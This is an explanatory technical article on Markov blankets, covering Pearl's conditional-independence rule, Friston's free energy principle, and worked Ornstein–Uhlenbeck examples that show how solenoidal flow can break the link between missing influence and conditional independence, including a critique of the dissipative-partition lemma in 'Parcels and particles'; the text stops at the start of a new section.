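# Markov blankets as agent boundaries, and whether dissipative dynamics guarantee conditional independence

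## What a Markov blanket is and how it came to be used as a boundary

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates one part of a system from the rest. Once the values of the blanket variables are known, observing one side gives no further information about the other. The term goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). Since 2013, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have used the idea to formally define the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings. That boundary is a premise of the free energy principle, Friston's proposal that systems with a Markov blanket can be described as inferring the causes of their sensory input. Some papers treat the blanket as a more or less automatic result of a system's dynamics. Critics have produced systems whose dynamics do not create one, and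 much of the disagreement is about what the word "blanket" means.

### Conditional independence

Course notes from UBC, the University of British Columbia, use a house with a burglar alarm as an example. Two neighbours, John and Mary, each phone the owner when they hear the alarm. Their calls go together: if John phones, the alarm is probably ringing, so Mary will probably phone too. But suppose the owner already knows that the alarm is ringing. Then John's call adds nothing. Mary will phone if she hears the bell, and whether John heard it makes no difference to her. The two calls are dependent, yet independent given the alarm. With J and M for the calls and A for the alarm,

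p(J, M | A) = p(J | A) p(M | A).

Extra knowledge can also create a dependence. A burglary and an earthquake are independent, but each can set off a house alarm. An owner who knows the alarm has gone off and then hears of an earthquake on the radio has less reason to suspect a burglar. The two causes became dependent when the owner learned of the alarm, their common effect.

### Pearl's rule for reading a blanket off a graph

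We can draw the example as a network with arrows from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, and from the alarm to each call. This network is a directed acyclic graph because its connections have a direction and following them never leads back to the starting point. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its children are the variables its own arrows point to.

*Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) showed how to find conditional independencies in such a graph by inspection. A path may link two variables through a third. If the arrows run through the middle variable (burglary → alarm → John's call) or out of it on both sides (John's call ← alarm → Mary's call), knowing the middle variable blocks the path. If both arrows run into it (burglary → alarm ← earthquake), the path is blocked until one learns the middle variable or anything downstream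 of it. Two variables are independent given a set of others if that set blocks every path between them.

To screen a variable off from the rest of the network, one needs to know its parents, its children, and its children's other parents. The other parents are needed because knowing a child opens the path to that child's other causes. The blanket of "burglary" is therefore the alarm and the earthquake. In a simple chain, the blanket of every variable between the two ends is its two neighbours. Pearl called such a set a "screening neighborhood" in 1986 and a "Markov blanket" in the book two years later. This rule for finding a blanket is still in everyday use. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring causes from data, restates it unchanged.

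Pearl defines a blanket of a variable X, without reference to graphs, as any set of other variables such that X is independent of everything outside the set, given the set. The set can be as large as all the other variables together, which trivially form a blanket because nothing is left outside. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) gives a less extreme example, a variable with one blanket of four members and another made up of only three of them. A Markov boundary is a blanket from which no member can be dropped without losing the independence. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) notes that in an acyclic graph the parents, children and co-parents of a variable form its only boundary if the distribution is "faithful" to the graph, meaning that it has no independencies beyond those the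 arrows imply. Many authors, including most who write on the free energy principle, say "blanket" when they mean the boundary.

Pearl also noted that conditional independence is a property of the probability distribution, and that the graph only displays it. For example, suppose several coins are tossed independently and a detector fires if any of them lands heads. A graph built in causal order has one arrow from each coin to the detector and no others, but a graph built starting from the detector has arrows between every pair of variables, even though the probabilities are the same.

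### From graphs to living cells

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) extended the Markov blanket to dynamical systems whose variables continuously influence one another and are disturbed by random fluctuations. He assumed that the system is ergodic, meaning that over a long run, the share of time it spends in a state equals the probability of finding it there. Such a system settles into a steady state, where the probability distribution over its states stays constant even though the individual variables keep changing.

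In the first step of what he called a heuristic proof, Friston argued that if parts of a system interact only through short-range forces, distant parts can influence each other only through whatever lies between them. From this he concluded that "the states of remote systems must be conditionally independent". The parts in between then form a Markov blanket. His main example is the surface of a cell, and his counterexample is a candle flame, where gas molecules stream off so fast that no pattern of interactions lasts long enough to count as a boundary.

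Friston then divided all the variables into four groups. Internal states (μ) belong to the system and external states (η) to its surroundings. The blanket (b) between them consists of sensory states (s), which external states influence, and active states (a), which they do not. For a cell, Friston identified the sensory states with the surface or membrane and the active states with structures such as the actin filaments of the cytoskeleton beneath it. The partition comes with a list of permitted influences, which Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, set out as a condition on the equations of motion:

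| Group | In a cell | Its rate of change may depend on | No direct influence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| External (η) | the surroundings | η, s, a | μ |
| Sensory (s) | the membrane | η, s, a | μ |
| Active (a) | actin filaments | s, a, μ | η |
| Internal (μ) | the cell's interior | s, a, μ | η |

Influence therefore runs in a circle, from the surroundings to the membrane, then to the interior, the cytoskeleton, and back to the surroundings. Friston compared this to the cycle of perception and action in an animal. The same partition applies to a brain, with the sense organs and muscles as its blanket. Philosophers still disagree about whether such a boundary is literally part of the organism or a feature of the model.

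To find the blanket in practice, Friston used Pearl's rule. In the simulation that accompanied the argument, he recorded which elements influenced which in a matrix A, with a 1 wherever one element acts on another, and computed

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA.

For a chosen set of internal elements, the first term gives their children, the second their parents, and the third their children's other parents. This is the 1986 recipe in matrix form, except that the arrows now represent physical influence over time.

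### What the free energy principle needs the blanket for

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, divide the history of the principle into two phases. From 2006 it was an informal argument about survival. An organism lasts only as long as it keeps to a limited range of states, against everything that tends to scatter it. In probabilistic terms it has to keep its surprisal low on average, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of a state. Surprisal is often intractable to compute, so Friston proposed that organisms lower a more manageable quantity that is never smaller, the variational free energy. In the second phase, the paper of 2013 turned the argument round. Friston now started from any system with a steady state and a Markov blanket, and argued that it will appear to minimise free energy simply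 because it exists. The quantity in question is

F(s, a, μ) = −ln p(s, a, μ) + D[ q(η | μ) ‖ p(η | s, a, μ) ].

The first term is the surprisal of the system's own states, including the blanket. In the second term, q is a probability distribution over external states that one assigns to each internal state, as though q were a belief. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the true distribution of external states given all other states. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprisal. If internal and active states change in a way that lowers F, then on Friston's reading they look as if they are improving a guess about the outside world and acting to keep the system in its usual condition.

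This account of inference needs a Markov blanket to specify what does the inferring and from what evidence. Internal states hold the belief, and sensory states are the data. Conditional independence adds that internal states carry no information about external states beyond what the blanket carries. For each blanket state, one can then pair the most likely internal state with a distribution over external states, and treat that internal state as encoding the distribution. In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019), Friston later made the blanket a condition for existence, assuming that anything that exists must have internal states that can be statistically separated from external ones.

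### Two meanings of "blanket"

Pearl's rule holds for graphs without cycles, but the partition describes a feedback loop. One can remove the cycle by drawing a separate copy of every variable for each moment, with arrows only from earlier to later copies. *Graphical modeling of stochastic processes driven by correlated errors* (Mogensen and Hansen, 2020) does this for a small system of this type. Pearl's rule applies to the unrolled graph, but it does not give the conditional independence that Friston's argument requires. A past external state affects the present external states and also, through past sensory states, the present internal states. Conditioning on the blanket's present state does not block this path between inside and outside, because the path runs entirely through the past.

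In *Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions*, Boege, Drton and colleagues (2024) determined which conditional independencies a pattern of influences guarantees in the steady state, whatever the strengths and forms of those influences. They considered systems whose variables drift under each other's influence while each receives its own independent noise. One variable is an ancestor of another if a chain of influences leads from the first to the second, and every variable counts as its own ancestor. Their theorem implies that when internal, external and blanket states make up the whole system, the pattern guarantees that internal and external states are independent given the blanket only if they have no ancestor in common. In a closed loop, every group is an ancestor of every other, so the pattern does not guarantee any conditional independence between them.

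The problem also arises without feedback. In a chain 1 → 2 → 3, Pearl's rule makes the two ends independent given the middle. If the same chain describes three continuously changing quantities, all measured at a single moment, that independence is no longer guaranteed, because variable 1 counts as an ancestor of both ends. Variable 3 responds to earlier values of variable 2, and the present value of 2 is a poor record of them. Boege and colleagues remark that this differs radically from the behaviour of acyclic networks. Their theorem allows the independence to hold in particular systems, but it must then result from something beyond the pattern of arrows.

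So there are two conditions that go by the name of a Markov blanket. One is about dynamics: internal and external states have no direct influence on each other. The other is about a distribution: in the steady state, internal and external states are independent given the blanket. The literature on the free energy principle has used both. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* defines the blanket by the absence of certain connections, while *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* defines it by the formula

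p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

*The Markov blankets of life* presents the second condition as a consequence of the first. Inside and outside are said to be conditionally independent because each can affect the other only through the blanket. This inference is disputed, and Biehl and colleagues proved by counterexample that neither condition implies the other. Some systems lack every influence the partition forbids, yet their internal and external states remain dependent given the blanket. Others have the conditional independence but also have forbidden influences.

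Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, call the pattern of influences a "perception-action interface" and keep "Markov blanket" for the statistical condition. Neuroscientists draw a similar distinction between anatomical connectivity (which brain regions have fibres between them) and functional connectivity (which regions show correlated activity). Two regions can be correlated without any fibre that joins them directly. The confusion over blankets is understandable, because Mogensen and Hansen describe a well-studied class of physical systems in which a missing influence and a conditional independence do coincide. These systems drift downhill on an energy landscape under equal noise.

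The first question is whether the coincidence extends to living things, which are not at equilibrium. If their internal and external states interact only through a blanket, do the dynamics guarantee that those states are independent given the blanket's present state? Even if they do, a Markov blanket may not be enough to mark out an agent. Millidge and colleagues point out that the mathematics is symmetrical between inside and outside, so the environment infers the system exactly as much as the system infers the environment. Friston himself asked in 2013 whether his result meant that there is lifelike behaviour everywhere.

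## How direct influence, circulating flow and conditional independence are related

Critics and defenders of the free energy principle draw different conclusions from the same equation. It connects direct influence and conditional independence with a third quantity, the circulation of probability in the steady state. Three variables are enough to show how it works. Let η be external, b the blanket and μ internal, with

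dη/dt = −κη + b + noise

db/dt = −κb + noise

dμ/dt = −κμ + b + noise

Each variable decays towards zero at rate κ, here 1, and has its own independent noise. The blanket variable b drives both η and μ with strength 1. Neither η nor μ acts on the other or on b, so the system satisfies every restriction in Friston's partition, whether one counts b as sensory or active. In one of Pearl's networks with the same arrows, η and μ would be independent given b. In this system's steady state, however, they still have a correlation of 0.2 given the current value of b.

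### The two parts of the flow

Systems of this kind obey a stochastic differential equation,

dx/dt = f(x) + ω,

where x stands for all the variables together, the flow f(x) is the predictable part of their motion, and ω is white noise with covariance 2Γ. The matrix Γ measures the strength of the noise. It is diagonal when the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others.

No one can predict a single trajectory, but the Fokker–Planck equation describes how the probability density p(x) over many trajectories changes. The equation conserves probability, which can leave one region only by moving into a neighbouring one. The flow carries probability along, and noise spreads it from regions of high density to regions of low density. In a steady state, the resulting current brings as much probability into each region as it takes out. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*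 (2025) describes two ways this can happen. At equilibrium, the current is zero at every point, a condition called detailed balance. Away from equilibrium, the current keeps circulating in closed loops.

Write ℑ(x) = −ln p(x) for the surprisal in the steady state, and ∇ℑ for its slope, which points in the direction where surprisal rises fastest. The flow then splits into two parts:

f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ.

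The gradient flow, −Γ∇ℑ, moves the system towards more probable states, just fast enough to offset the spreading caused by noise. The solenoidal flow, Q∇ℑ, is always at right angles to the slope because the matrix Q is antisymmetric (Q_ij = −Q_ji), so it runs along contours of equal probability. *The Free Energy Principle and Free Markets* compares the two flows to water swirling down a plughole. Gradient flow carries the water towards the hole, while solenoidal flow carries it around. In a steady state, noise keeps throwing the water back out.

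Millidge and colleagues confirm the formula by substituting it into the Fokker–Planck equation. The gradient flow and the spreading cancel, which leaves a sum of terms Q_ij ∂²p/∂x_i∂x_j. Exchanging i and j in any term gives another term of equal size and opposite sign, so the sum is zero and p does not change.

None of this depends on the free energy principle. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (Da Costa, 2023) traces the split between gradient and solenoidal flow to work in statistical physics by Graham in 1977, and the circulating current to Nelson in 1967. The thesis also proves that, under mild smoothness conditions, a density is stationary exactly when the flow divides into these two parts. It shows that they can be told apart by playing a film of the system in its steady state backwards, which reverses the solenoidal flow but leaves the gradient flow unchanged.

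### From the flow to conditional independence

To find out which variables influence which, one differentiates the flow. If Q and Γ are constant, the result, as Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, give it, is

J = (Q − Γ)H.

The Jacobian J records direct influence. Its entry J_ημ is the effect of μ on the rate of change of η, and it is zero if μ does not act on η. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the surprisal and records statistical dependence. Suppose that H_ημ is zero everywhere. Then the slope of the surprisal in the η direction does not depend on μ, which is possible only if the surprisal is a function of η and b plus a function of μ and b. Since p is the exponential of minus the surprisal, the sum becomes a product,

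p(η, b, μ) = g(η, b) h(μ, b),

and this means that η and μ are independent given b.

In general H varies from point to point, so a zero in H_ημ at one point does not establish conditional independence. In a Gaussian system, H is the same everywhere and equals the inverse of the covariance matrix. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a Gaussian blanket by a block of zeros in that inverse. The same matrix also gives the size of any remaining dependence, because the partial correlation of η and μ given b is −H_ημ/√(H_ηη H_μμ).

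The sign convention for Q differs between papers. Friston and colleagues write the flow as above, though one of their displayed matrices has the signs on its diagonal reversed. Da Costa and colleagues write −(Γ + Q)∇ℑ, so their Q is minus the one used here. The choice only determines which direction of rotation counts as positive, but mixing the two conventions in a calculation will give wrong results.

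### Without circulation, the link is exact

If nothing circulates, Q is zero. With independent noise, Γ is diagonal, and the equation for the influence of μ on η shrinks to

J_ημ = −Γ_η H_ημ.

The noise strength Γ_η is positive, so J_ημ is zero exactly when H_ημ is. A missing influence therefore guarantees conditional independence, as *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) concludes. This is the strongest result in favour of the view that blankets follow from dynamics. It is exact and requires neither linear flow nor a Gaussian distribution.

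A nonlinear system shows the result at work. Let the noise strengths all be 1 and let the surprisal be, up to a constant,

½(η − b²)² + ½(μ − b²)² + ½b².

The gradient flow then gives dη/dt = b² − η + noise and dμ/dt = b² − μ + noise. Neither equation contains the other variable. Once b is known, η and μ scatter independently around b². The equation for b, however, is

db/dt = −b + 2b(η − b²) + 2b(μ − b²) + noise,

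so b has to respond to both of the variables that it drives.

Because H is symmetric, J_ij/Γ_i must equal J_ji/Γ_j when there is no circulation, so every influence comes with an influence in return. This restricts Friston's partition, in which external states may not influence active ones and internal states may not influence sensory ones. At equilibrium, active states therefore cannot influence external ones, and sensory states cannot influence internal ones. The remaining influences form a chain, external–sensory–active–internal, in which neighbours influence each other. Friston and colleagues associate this special case with a simple cell, where the membrane shields the cytoskeleton from the surroundings. An organism whose sense organs act directly on its brain, with no influence in return, needs circulation.

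The assumption of independent noise also matters. If the same random shocks affect η and μ, the two can remain dependent given b even without circulating flow or direct influence between them. In the equation, shared noise appears as off-diagonal entries in Γ, which can prevent terms from cancelling, much as Q does.

### The steady state of the three-variable system

The system with which the section began is linear, so its steady state is Gaussian and its covariance matrix Σ contains everything one needs. To find Σ one solves the Lyapunov equation,

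JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2Γ = 0.

Godrèche and Luck (2018), in *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*, derive it by following the covariance through time. The first two terms are the rate at which the flow changes the covariance, and 2Γ is the rate at which noise adds to it. In a steady state the changes must balance. A solution exists if the variables return to zero when the noise stops, as they do here. (Godrèche and Luck write B for −J, and their Q also has the opposite sign.)

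With κ = 1, one can solve the equation one entry at a time:

- For the variance of b, −2Σ_bb + 2 = 0, so Σ_bb = 1.
- For the covariance of η and b, −2Σ_ηb + Σ_bb = 0, so Σ_ηb = 0.5. By symmetry Σ_μb is also 0.5.
- For the covariance of η and μ, −2Σ_ημ + Σ_ηb + Σ_μb = 0, so Σ_ημ = 0.5.
- For the variance of η, −2Σ_ηη + 2Σ_ηb + 2 = 0, so Σ_ηη = 1.5, and the same goes for μ.

Boege and colleagues' "trek rule" provides an independent check. In a system without feedback, it calculates each covariance by summing contributions from the routes by which a common source reaches both variables. When all decay rates and noise strengths are 1, a route with l steps to one variable and r steps to the other contributes the product of the influences along it, multiplied by the binomial coefficient (l + r choose l) and divided by 2^(l + r). The only route to both η and μ starts at b and has one step on each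 side, so it contributes 2/4, which is again 0.5.

In the order (η, b, μ), the covariance matrix and its inverse are:

| | Σ: η | Σ: b | Σ: μ | H: η | H: b | H: μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5/6 | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1/3 | 4/3 | −1/3 |
| μ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1/6 | −1/3 | 5/6 |

The entry H_ημ is −1/6, where a blanket would require 0. The partial correlation between η and μ given b is (1/6)/(5/6) = 0.2, compared with an ordinary correlation of 1/3, so knowing b removes some but not all of the dependence between inside and outside. The best prediction of η is 0.5b given b alone, and 0.4b + 0.2μ given both b and μ. Adding μ removes only 4% of the variance in η that remains once b is known. This reduction shrinks as κ grows but never reaches zero.

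The dependence comes from the past of b. Suppose a random shock raised b by 1 a time t ago. It now contributes e^(−t) to b and t·e^(−t) to both η and μ, so its effect is mainly in b at first and later mainly in η and μ. An observer who sees only that b is now zero cannot tell whether no shocks occurred or a recent negative shock cancelled the remainder of an older positive one. In the second case, η and μ are probably both still high, so a high μ is evidence for a high η. Knowing the whole history of b would remove the ambiguity.

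### How circulation hides the dependence

The equation J = (Q − Γ)H has to account for a zero in J alongside a −1/6 in H. Multiplying both sides by Σ gives Q = JΣ + Γ, and with the numbers above

Q_ηb = Q_μb = 1/2 and Q_ημ = 0.

Probability circulates between η and b and between μ and b, but not directly between η and μ. The order of events shows this circulation, because b moves first and η follows. In a film played backwards, η would move first, so a viewer could tell that the film was reversed.

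Each influence in the system is the sum of a contribution from the gradient flow and one from the solenoidal flow:

| Influence | From gradient flow | From solenoidal flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| b on η | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| η on b | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| μ on η | 1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |

The last row shows why the leak occurs. The gradient flow contains an influence of μ on η, with its size set by their statistical dependence. The circulation between η and b contains an equal and opposite term that cancels it, so the equations of motion show no influence of μ on η. In the second row, the same kind of cancellation turns a mutual influence between b and η into a one-way influence.

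Heins and Da Costa give the general rule. If μ has no influence on η, and η is a single variable, then

H_ημ = (1/Γ_η) Σ_i Q_ηi H_iμ,

where the sum runs over every variable except η. In the example only b contributes, and the result is ½ × (−⅓) = −1/6. A dependence between inside and outside can thus arise from circulation on one side of the blanket combined with ordinary dependence on the other. Aguilera and colleagues list the absence of solenoidal coupling between internal and external states among the assumptions of the free energy principle. The three-variable system satisfies that assumption and still has no blanket, although it would fail the stricter conditions on Q in some later papers.

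At least some researchers who work with the principle accept that dynamics with the structure of a blanket do not, in general, produce a steady state with that structure (*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, 2025).

Whether circulation breaks a blanket depends on how it is arranged as well as on how strong it is, because its contributions can cancel each other. Consider a ring of four variables in which external drives sensory, sensory drives internal, internal drives active and active drives external. All the decay rates and noise strengths are 1, and all the influences are 1/2. Every influence runs one way, so probability circulates. The sum for H_ημ now has two terms, one through the sensory variable and one through the active variable. They are equal and opposite, so the blanket is exact. Godrèche and Luck found something similar in a ring of coupled spins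 (a simple model of a magnet), whose steady state stays the same however asymmetric the influences between neighbours become. In an open chain of the same spins, the steady state does depend on the asymmetry.

### Blankets with direct influence across them

The cancellation can also work in reverse, giving a system an exact blanket even though its internal and external states act on each other directly. In a three-variable example, Da Costa and colleagues choose a Gaussian steady state in which H_ημ is zero and add circulation between η and μ. In the resulting equations, η pushes μ up with strength 2 and μ pushes η down with strength 2, but they are still independent given b.

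Heins (2022), in *Particular flows and attracting sets*, starts from the same kind of steady state but allows circulation only between b and its two neighbours. Even this produces a direct influence between η and μ, in one direction if the circulation is on one side of the blanket and in both directions if it is on both sides. Heins fixes the independence and obtains an influence, which is the reverse of the running example, where holding the direct influence at zero produced a dependence.

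Conditional independence in the steady state does not rule out direct coupling, but *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) still treats the blanket condition as ensuring that internal and control states have no direct coupling to external ones. An author who wants both properties has to assume both, or assume one and find a condition on Q that guarantees the other.

For the same reason, one cannot recover the influences in a system from observations of its state at separate moments. *Identifiability in Continuous Lyapunov Models* (2022) notes that with p variables, the Lyapunov equation supplies p(p + 1)/2 constraints, but J has p² entries. For three variables, that means six constraints on nine unknowns, and the remaining three are the independent entries of Q. If one removes all the circulation from the running example, the distribution stays the same, but J becomes −H, so η and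 μ attract each other directly with strength 1/6. The two systems produce identical snapshots, although only one of them has direct influence across the blanket.

### When the circulation depends on the state

So far Q has been constant. Friston and colleagues insist, against Biehl and colleagues, that the split into two flows is not limited to linear systems, and Da Costa's proof supports them. In a nonlinear system, though, Q generally changes from place to place, and the short formulas are then incomplete. The flow needs a correction, −∇·Q, whose component for variable u is −Σ_i ∂Q_ui/∂x_i. Without it the density would not stay constant. The Jacobian gains two terms, which Heins and Da Costa write out:

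J_uv = Σ_i (Q − Γ)_ui H_iv + Σ_i (∂Q_ui/∂x_v)(∂ℑ/∂x_i) − Σ_i ∂²Q_ui/∂x_i∂x_v.

The first new term appears when variable v changes how fast other variables circulate. The second is the effect of v on the correction.

Either term can create an influence with no statistical trace. Suppose that η, b and μ are completely independent in the steady state, each with variance 1, and that μ sets the speed at which η and b rotate around each other (Q_ηb = μ). With noise strengths of 1, the equations are

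dη/dt = −η + μb + noise

db/dt = −b − μη + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + noise

Here μ acts directly on both of the other variables. But the joint distribution of η and b is round, and rotating a round distribution at any speed leaves it unchanged, so the steady state shows no effect of μ. The extra terms can also cancel an influence that would otherwise reveal a dependence. So when Q varies, identifying a blanket from the zeros in J and Q also requires knowing what each entry of Q depends on. If H_ημ is zero everywhere, there is still a blanket, regardless of Q.

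### The symmetric system, and two meanings of "dissipative"

The running example becomes an equilibrium system if b and η drive each other with strength 1/2, b and μ do the same, and the decay rates and noise stay as they were. The Jacobian is then symmetric. *Parcels and particles* (2020), a study of Markov blankets in the brain, states that "symmetric coupling guarantees detailed balance". This is true when the noise is equally strong in every variable. Godrèche and Luck give a more general condition, that the matrix JΓ be symmetric, which allows for unequal noise. Both conditions hold here, so Q is zero and H is −J, with rows (1, −1/2, 0), (−1/2, 1, −1/2) and (0, −1/2, 1). The blanket is exact because the corner entries of H are zero.

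| | b drives η and μ | Mutual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of b on η and on μ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Influence of η and of μ on b | 0 | 1/2 |
| Variance of η and of μ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correlation of η and μ | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Partial correlation given b | 0.2 | 0 |
| Circulation Q_ηb | 1/2 | 0 |
| Entropy production per unit time | 1 | 0 |

An observer who sees only η and μ at a single moment cannot tell the two systems apart, because the variances and correlation of η and μ are the same in both. The systems differ in how much of that correlation the present value of b explains, which is all of it in the symmetric system.

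The last row of the table concerns the word "dissipative", which has two meanings in this debate. Many papers call the gradient flow "dissipative" and the solenoidal flow "conservative". These names suit a system approaching a steady state, because the gradient flow reduces any departure from the final distribution and the solenoidal flow alone does not. But physicists also use "dissipation" for the heat that a system gives off, and *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* shows that in a steady state this heat comes entirely from the circulating current. A living cell is dissipative in this second sense, because it must keep using energy to stay as it is. The symmetric system above has plenty of gradient flow but gives off no heat. Anyone who argues that dissipation produces Markov blankets therefore has to specify which meaning they intend, because strong gradient flow pushes a system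 towards the case where the link between influence and independence is exact, whereas high heat output is a sign of the circulation that can break that link.

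## The claim that strong dissipation guarantees a blanket

The claim appears as a lemma in the appendix to the 2020 preprint of *Parcels and particles*, a brain imaging paper by Friston and six co-authors. They want to divide recorded brain activity into parcels, each with its own Markov blanket, and describe how the parcels affect one another through their blankets alone. They find the blankets by looking for zeros in the Jacobian, so they need a missing influence to imply conditional independence. They concede that this is "a little more delicate" in a dynamical system than in one of Pearl's graphs, and in the lemma they try to give sufficient conditions for it.

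They call a partition "dissipative" if internal and external states do not directly influence each other and at least one group of states (external, blanket or internal) has large negative entries on the diagonal of J. Those entries are the rates at which the variables return to rest when undisturbed. In the three-variable example, they are all −κ. According to the lemma, the sensory and active states of any dissipative partition form a Markov blanket in the statistical sense.

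The idea is reasonable. The leak in the three-variable system comes from the past of b, and if every disturbance dies out quickly, less of that past still affects the system.

### The proof

The proof starts by rearranging J = (Q − Γ)H into

H = −(Γ − Q)⁻¹J.

This is of no use without Q, which itself depends on the steady state. Friston and his co-authors eliminate Q by using the fact that H is symmetric. The right-hand side is symmetric only if

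JQ + QJᵀ = ΓJᵀ − JΓ,

and for a stable system these linear equations have exactly one solution. Q therefore follows from J and Γ, and so does H.

They then take three variables, one from each group, give them all a noise strength of 1, and subtract κ from every diagonal entry of J. The entries J_ημ and J_μη are zero, while the other influences can have any strength, which stays fixed as κ increases. Each entry of H comes out as a ratio of two polynomials in κ. For large κ, the leading terms are

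H_ηη ≈ κ

H_ηb ≈ −½(J_ηb + J_bη)

H_ημ ≈ (J_bη J_bμ − J_ηb J_μb)/4κ.

The internal-external entry tends to zero as κ grows, and the paper concludes from this that internal and external states are conditionally independent "for sufficiently dissipative systems".

That wording is too strong, because an entry that tends to zero need not reach it. In the running example, the exact value is

H_ημ = −κ/(4κ² + 2),

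which is −1/6 at κ = 1 and is not zero at any finite κ. However fast the variables decay, they are never "sufficiently dissipative" for an exact blanket. The lemma supports only the weaker claim that the blanket is a good approximation when κ is large.

A shortcut in the proof is also a problem. To simplify the algebra, Friston and his co-authors replace the inverse of Γ − Q with Γ + Q, which ignores Q² and higher powers. Q is of order 1/κ and J is of order κ, so the omitted product Q²J is of order 1/κ, the same order as the leak they are trying to measure. Applied literally to the three-variable system, the shortened formula gives H_ημ = 0 for every κ, even κ = 1, where the partial correlation is 0.2. The leading term they print is still correct.

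### The same result without the shortcut

Aguilera and colleagues derived an equivalent formula by another method, for any number of variables. They separated J into decay and coupling. With a common decay rate κ, this means

J = −κI + C,

where I is the identity matrix and C contains the influences of the variables on one another. With noise strengths of 1, the Lyapunov equation becomes

Σ = (1/κ)I + (1/2κ)(CΣ + ΣCᵀ).

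If one keeps replacing Σ on the right with the whole right-hand side, the result is a series in powers of C/κ. Inverting the series gives

H = κI − ½(C + Cᵀ) + (1/4κ)(CᵀC − CCᵀ) + smaller terms.

The expansion is useful only when the influences are weak compared with the decay rate. Aguilera and colleagues made the equivalent assumption that C was small, with κ set to 1. Their general formula also fills a gap in the lemma, which Friston and colleagues proved for single variables, relying on numerical work for larger systems.

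The internal-external entry of CᵀC − CCᵀ is the difference between two products, J_ηb J_μb and J_bη J_bμ. The first is large when the blanket drives both sides, and it makes them rise and fall together, as in the running example. The second is large when both sides drive the blanket. Learning the blanket's state then creates a negative dependence between them, as the alarm did with the burglary and the earthquake. If the two products are equal, as in the symmetric system where every influence is 1/2, the leading part of the leak disappears.

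Under Friston's partition, no blanket variable is influenced by both sides, so J_bη J_bμ is zero for each one, and this sort of cancellation cannot happen within a single blanket variable. The remaining contributions can still cancel if one blanket variable drives the two sides in the same direction and another drives them in opposite directions.

Both derivations treat Q as constant, which is correct for linear systems. The published version of *Parcels and particles* (2021) leaves out the extra terms for nonlinear systems, on the stated assumption that Q and the noise strength change slowly.

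### What happens as decay gets faster

With the influences of b on η and μ fixed at 1 and the noise unchanged, solving the Lyapunov equation for general κ gives these results:

| | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation of η and μ given b, 1/(4κ² + 1) | 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.0025 |
| Correlation of η and μ, ignoring b, 1/(2κ² + 1) | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| Correlation of either side with b, 1/√(4κ² + 2) | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
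| Share of the covariance of η and μ that b accounts for | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy production per unit time, 1/κ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The top row supports the lemma. At κ = 10, the partial correlation is so small that detecting it would take a very large sample. When κ is large, doubling it cuts the partial correlation to about a quarter, but cuts the correlation between each side and the blanket only to about half.

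This difference is the real content of the lemma, and it depends on the absence of direct influence between inside and outside. If μ also acted directly on η with strength 1, the partial correlation at κ = 10 would be about 0.05, some twenty times larger. A dependence that has to pass through the blanket involves two weak influences, whose product is smaller than either alone. An analyst willing to ignore dependences below a certain size can therefore treat weakly coupled systems as if they had blankets.

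But the other rows show that the blanket gets no better at separating the two sides. Conditioning on b removes exactly half of the covariance between η and μ, whatever the value of κ. The remaining half shrinks only because the total does. In the limit, all three variables are independent, so η and μ are independent whether or not we condition on b. In the symmetric system, by contrast, conditioning on b removes all of the covariance at any coupling strength for which the system is stable.

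The limit is especially awkward for the free energy principle, which relies on the blanket to carry information from outside to inside. The blanket state b accounts for 17% of the variance of η at κ = 1 but only 0.25% at κ = 10, where the best guess about the outside world hardly changes with b. A system that approaches conditional independence this way can therefore infer almost nothing about the outside world from its blanket.

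The improvement occurs because the system is approaching equilibrium. The circulation Q_ηb is 1/(2κ), so it fades as κ grows, and without circulation a missing influence does guarantee conditional independence. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as an "asymptotic approximation to a weak-coupling equilibrium".

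### Fast compared with what

Whether a decay rate is large depends on how it compares with the strength of the influences between variables. Its numerical value depends on the units, since 1 per second is the same rate as 60 per minute, and a change of units cannot create a blanket.

Multiplying all of J by a constant shows this. If J becomes 10J and the noise stays the same, the Lyapunov equation still holds with Σ divided by 10. All variances and covariances shrink by the same factor, so the correlations don't change. In the running example, the decay rates and the influences of b on η and μ are now all 10. The diagonal entries of J are as negative as in the last column of the table, but the partial correlation is still 0.2.

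In the lemma, "dissipative" therefore has to mean "weakly coupled relative to decay". Friston and his co-authors assume this in the proof by keeping the influences fixed while κ grows, but they do not include it in their definition of a dissipative partition.

### It matters which states are fast

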